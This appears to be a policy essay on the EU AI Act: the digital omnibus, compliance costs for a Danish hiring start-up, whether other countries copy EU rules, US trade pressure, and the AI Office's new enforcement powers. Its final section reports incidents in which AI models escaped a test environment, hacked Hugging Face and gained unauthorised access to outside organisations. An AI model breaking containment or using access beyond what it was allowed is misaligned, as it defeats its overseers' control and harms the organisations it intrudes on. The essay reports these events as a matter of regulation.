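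Opponents of simplification feared that people would lose protection. Supporters of the omnibus often said that the AI Act repeated duties from the GDPR and other laws. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk* argued that these supporters overestimated how well those laws deal with problems specific to AI, and that the Act already explains how its duties fit with those in other laws. The unfinished part of the omnibus may also hurt workers. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, described a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have requested their data to defend their rights at work.

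The final law satisfied few people. In Parliament, liberal and right-wing groups said it did not simplify enough, while the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) found industry and digital-rights groups similarly divided over the EU's wider deregulation programme. Engtoft Larsen's remark doesn't fully refute either side. Even if simplification does little for innovation, it may save companies pointless work, but a small saving may not justify removing a useful protection.

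### A Danish hiring tool

A twenty-person company in Aarhus whose software ranks job applicants, for example, will have to meet the usual duties for high-risk systems, because hiring is a high-risk use. The exemption for harmless tools doesn't apply, because ranking applicants means profiling them. The company will also have to run a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing and dealing with faults. It can certify its own compliance without an outside inspector.

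If the company puts its software on the market before these duties start in December 2027, it can keep selling it without meeting them as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The rule therefore favours companies that leave their designs largely unchanged, though few software companies could do that for long.

The sixteen-month delay leaves job applicants with less protection. They can still use the GDPR to see their data and challenge a fully automated rejection, and they can sue an employer for discrimination. But neither the GDPR nor discrimination law requires the company to test its software for bias before selling it, so the critics are right that other laws don't make up for the delay.

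The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost of meeting the requirements at about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000. A study for the Commission from the same year estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Both forecasts are based on the first draft of the Act, before the omnibus let small companies simplify compliance, but they still show that the cost would be hardest to bear early in a company's life. If the Aarhus company had raised €1 million in seed money, setting up the system would take between a fifth and a third of it. After a Series B round of €20 million, it would take less than 2 per cent.

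These figures support Engtoft Larsen's claim for companies at Series B or C, the ones she was talking about, but not for companies that have just started, which may never reach Series B. The omnibus gives most relief to small companies, so it could matter more to them than she suggested.

Her complaint about 27 markets also applies to the company in Aarhus. Its documents under the AI Act are valid in Germany as well as Denmark, but it still has to make the software work in German, adapt to German rules on employees' data, and perhaps wait for a customer's works council to agree. No reliable figure exists for what this costs one start-up. For the economy as a whole, the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between European countries are equivalent to a tariff of 44 per cent on goods and 110 per cent on services. Economists infer such figures from how little countries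 trade with each other, so the estimates include the effects of language and habit, which laws cannot remove. The estimates support her view that barriers between national markets are a problem, but they are only a rough guide to its size.

The evidence best supports her point about money. The European Investment Bank found in 2024 that, ten years after their founding, growing EU companies had raised about half as much capital as comparable companies in San Francisco. Draghi estimated that the EU needed an extra €750 to €800 billion of investment a year across the whole economy. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), supporters of the omnibus promised that the entire package would save €5 billion by 2029. That figure may understate the benefit, since savings on paperwork leave out products that companies never launched because of the rules, but the benefit would have to be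 far larger for the omnibus to matter as much as capital.

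## Whether the rest of the world follows EU rules

At the Davos panel in January 2026, Engtoft Larsen also defended EU rules by saying that other countries want them. She said ministers from the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, had urged Europe to hold its position because it is "setting fundamental global standards" where no others exist. She was recalling conversations, and Thian's report of the panel doesn't identify the ministers, their countries or the laws they meant. Ministers also have some reason to be polite about Europe when they talk to a European diplomat.

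Engtoft Larsen said, more vaguely, that other countries are "still looking to Europe for the fundamental values at stake". The article's boldest claim, that other countries often adopt European standards in some way, is Thian's summary of both speakers' views. The examples given are the GDPR, the AI Act and the DMA, but Engtoft Larsen may not have named any of them.

Her ministry, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had made a similar claim in its 2024 strategy. It wrote that EU digital law had "paved the way for legislation and governance far beyond the EU's borders", but gave no example of a foreign law. The general claim was therefore already Danish policy, and she added the conversations with ministers.

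### How EU rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules through the pull of the EU's market. It has two forms. In the first, companies apply an EU rule to customers everywhere because that is cheaper than running two versions of a product. In the second, other governments copy the rule into their own law. Bradford gives five conditions for companies to do this of their own accord:

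- The EU market is too valuable to abandon.
- The EU has the expertise and the powers to enforce its rules.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a product that meets them is legal in other countries too.
- The rules protect people who stay where they are, such as consumers, so a company can't escape by moving its headquarters.
- The product is hard to split into a European version and a version for everyone else.

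The GDPR is the usual example of both forms. Apple and Google adopted its standards for their whole market, and it inspired California's privacy law of 2018 and Brazil's of 2020 (Crum 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*).

If a country has no AI law, EU rules can set the standard there only if companies choose to follow them worldwide. Taken literally, what the ministers told Engtoft Larsen depends on companies doing so. The ministers may also have meant that they wanted a model for laws they had yet to write. Her own remark about values does not depend on companies following EU rules or governments copying them, since a minister can admire Europe's values and still write a very different law.

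Engtoft Larsen called the single digital market Europe's lever in the world, which is close to Bradford's theory of how EU rules spread. Her ministry had instead credited partnerships and the EU's digital diplomacy, which the EU does not need under Bradford's theory.

### One product or two

Crum, a political scientist in Amsterdam, doubts that the AI Act will spread as the GDPR did. A social network is most useful when everyone is on the same one, so its owner has good reason to run it the same way everywhere. AI applications are more like plug-ins, because a carmaker can replace one AI model with another and a developer can adapt its product to each market.

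Apple has shown that a company can limit EU-required changes to the EU, even for a tightly controlled product. To comply with the DMA, Apple opened the iPhone to rival app stores in March 2024, but only in the EU. It opened the iPhone to rival stores in Japan in December 2025, only after Japan had passed its own law on smartphone competition in June 2024.

AI companies can also withhold their products from Europe. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU from the versions that can process images. Meta had earlier blamed unpredictable regulation in Europe, by which it mainly meant data protection rules.

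Crum's argument is weaker for the most capable general-purpose models. These are so expensive to train that a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities are just as useful outside Europe. If the AI Act makes developers test more carefully, people elsewhere benefit too.

The developers have mostly accepted the EU's terms. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed its code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show they comply with the chapter on these models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). But the signatures don't show that the EU changed what the companies do, because AI companies helped draft the code and several had already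 published their own safety policies.

### What other countries took from the AI Act

South Korea and Vietnam now have AI laws, and Brazil's Senate has approved a bill. All three follow the AI Act's risk-based approach without copying the whole Act.

| Country | Stage | Similar to the AI Act | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since 22 January 2026 | Risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" uses such as hiring and lending; labels on AI-generated content | No list of banned uses; maximum fine of 30 million won, about €18,000 |
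| Brazil | Senate vote in December 2024; bill sent to the Chamber of Deputies | Banned uses; duties for high-risk uses; a right to an explanation | Payment to copyright holders whose work developers use for training |
| Vietnam | In force since 1 March 2026 | Risk levels; checks on high-risk systems; labels on AI-generated content | State funding and other support for the AI industry in the same law |

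The South Korean law came into force the day after Engtoft Larsen spoke in Davos. It is good evidence that other governments find the EU's approach useful, but its maximum fine is trivial for a large company, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. Brazil's senators went further than the EU on payment for data, an issue she had raised in 2023. She had wanted developers to pay minorities for data in their languages, and the Brazilian bill would make developers pay at least copyright owners.

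Vietnam is the hardest case to reconcile with her remark about values. It is a one-party state, and it can adopt risk categories without the independent courts that Europeans can turn to when an authority treats them unfairly. Crum summarises a related warning from the researchers Almada and Radu, who argue that the AI Act takes its method from product safety law, which is poorly suited to protecting fundamental rights. The Act could therefore, in their view, become a global standard without protecting those rights adequately.

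Crum thinks Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance describes the AI Act's influence better than the Brussels effect does. In this theory, governments that face the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch one another's results and borrow what seems to work, without any one of them setting the standard for the rest. Crum adds that the AI Act is hard to copy in full because it mostly prescribes procedures and leaves the details to later standards and codes.

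This forecast dates from August 2025, before the South Korean and Vietnamese laws took effect, and it has been fairly accurate so far. It was less accurate about which parts of the Act other countries would copy. Crum thought they might well copy the bans, which are among the Act's few precise rules, but South Korea left out the bans and adopted the looser duties.

Europe also follows standards set outside the EU. After Australia barred children under 16 from social media in 2025, several European countries discussed limits of their own. They included Denmark, where Engtoft Larsen's own government wanted to block access for under-15s, with possible exceptions for 13- and 14-year-olds whose parents agree, Euronews (2026) reported in the same month as the Davos panel.

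Governments looking for a model also have offers from the United States and China. Mok, a Stanford researcher and former Hong Kong legislator, compares the two countries' July 2025 plans in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2025 paper for the European Liberal Forum. The United States promised to export its AI technology to allies, while China offered to share technology and cooperate on rules through the United Nations. Mok doesn't take the Chinese offer at face value, but notes that it is at least addressed to the rest of the world.

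Many governments also want their own language models, trained on their own languages and cultures, and Mok thinks this fragmentation weakens the Brussels effect. Mok proposes a "Brussels Agenda", in which the EU would stop relying on the size of its market and work on international standards while upholding human rights and the rule of law. The Danish strategy had already moved in that direction by planning partnerships with countries such as Brazil, India and Kenya.

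Those countries may not want rules as strict as Europe's. The strategy reproduces a 2022 Ipsos survey in which 71 per cent of respondents in India and 57 per cent in Brazil agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 37 per cent in Germany and 31 per cent in France. Governments are under less pressure to regulate a technology that their people like, though those people may still want it regulated.

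### American pressure

The American government takes the Brussels effect seriously enough to fight it. "We're not going to let Europe control the global regulation of our companies", Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said in July 2026, according to Axios' *Trump escalates EU tech fight with new tariff threat* (2026).

The dispute had intensified a year earlier. In July 2025 the EU and the United States agreed on a 15 per cent tariff on most European goods. Liboreiro and Corlin (2025) reported in *EU defends sovereign right to regulate tech against Trump's latest tariff threat* that the Commission refused to make concessions on the DSA, the DMA or the AI Act in those talks. The next month President Trump threatened "substantial additional tariffs" on countries with digital laws that, in his view, discriminated against American companies. The Commission's chief spokesperson, Paula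 Pinho, replied that the EU and its member states had a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on their own territory.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, told the US Congress that the DSA and DMA had no jurisdiction in the United States, according to AFP's *EU vows to enforce tech rules, despite Trump pressure* (2025). That is legally correct, but it doesn't settle Greer's complaint, since in the first form of the Brussels effect an American company changes what it does in America because of a law that doesn't apply there.

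Armangau reported in *EU must ‘stand by the promises made’ on digital rules* that in November 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, offered to deal with the 50 per cent US tariffs on steel and aluminium if the EU found a more "balanced" way of applying its digital rules. In December Greer's office named European companies it might retaliate against, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country.

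Greer's office also warned that it would "take a similar approach to other countries that pursue an EU-style strategy", according to Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025). This warning matters more to Engtoft Larsen's claim than any tariff on Europe, because the EU can survive a trade dispute with the United States much more easily than Kenya or Vietnam can. A minister there who praises EU rules in private may have good reason not to copy them.

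South Korea has already made a promise of this kind. Its trade deal with the United States commits it not to discriminate against American companies in digital policy, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that wants the US government to act against such rules. The Korea Times (2026) reported that Greer told Congress in April 2026 that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital regulation from South Korea, Australia and the EU. South Korea's AI law nevertheless took effect. A promise not to discriminate still allows rules that apply equally to everyone, though the two governments may disagree about which rules those are.

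The EU has continued to penalise American companies. It fined X €120 million under the DSA in December 2025 and opened a new investigation in January over its chatbot, Grok. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under the DMA. Trump called the fine illegal and announced a trade investigation that could lead to another tariff. The EU also softened the AI Act during these months, but European companies and governments had asked for that, so it is hard to tell how much American pressure contributed.

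### The first test of the AI Act's enforcement

Companies have little reason to follow an EU rule anywhere if the EU doesn't enforce it at home. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, demand documents from them, have independent experts evaluate a model, order changes to it and restrict its sale. The office can fine a developer just for refusing to answer an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

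The office is small for this job. Soares reported that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and that the Commission wanted 38 more in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for firm enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

The first serious cases arose before the Commission could punish breaches of the AI Act. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. The Act's duties already applied to both companies.

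By late August the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen said the office was asking developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of.

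Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The main legal difficulty is that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore cannot act on either incident, because both happened during tests. But the duty to assess and reduce serious risks also covers risks from a model's development, and the research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a model which hacks a real company is being tested in real-world conditions. The companies could reply that "testing in real-world conditions"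 means deliberate trials, and that nobody planned for the models to get out.

If the Commission's reading prevails, EU law will affect how companies in San Francisco contain their models during tests, and people everywhere will benefit from safer testing even if their own governments pass no law. If it doesn't, the Act would govern models only once they are on sale in Europe, and other governments would need their own rules for what companies do in the laboratory.
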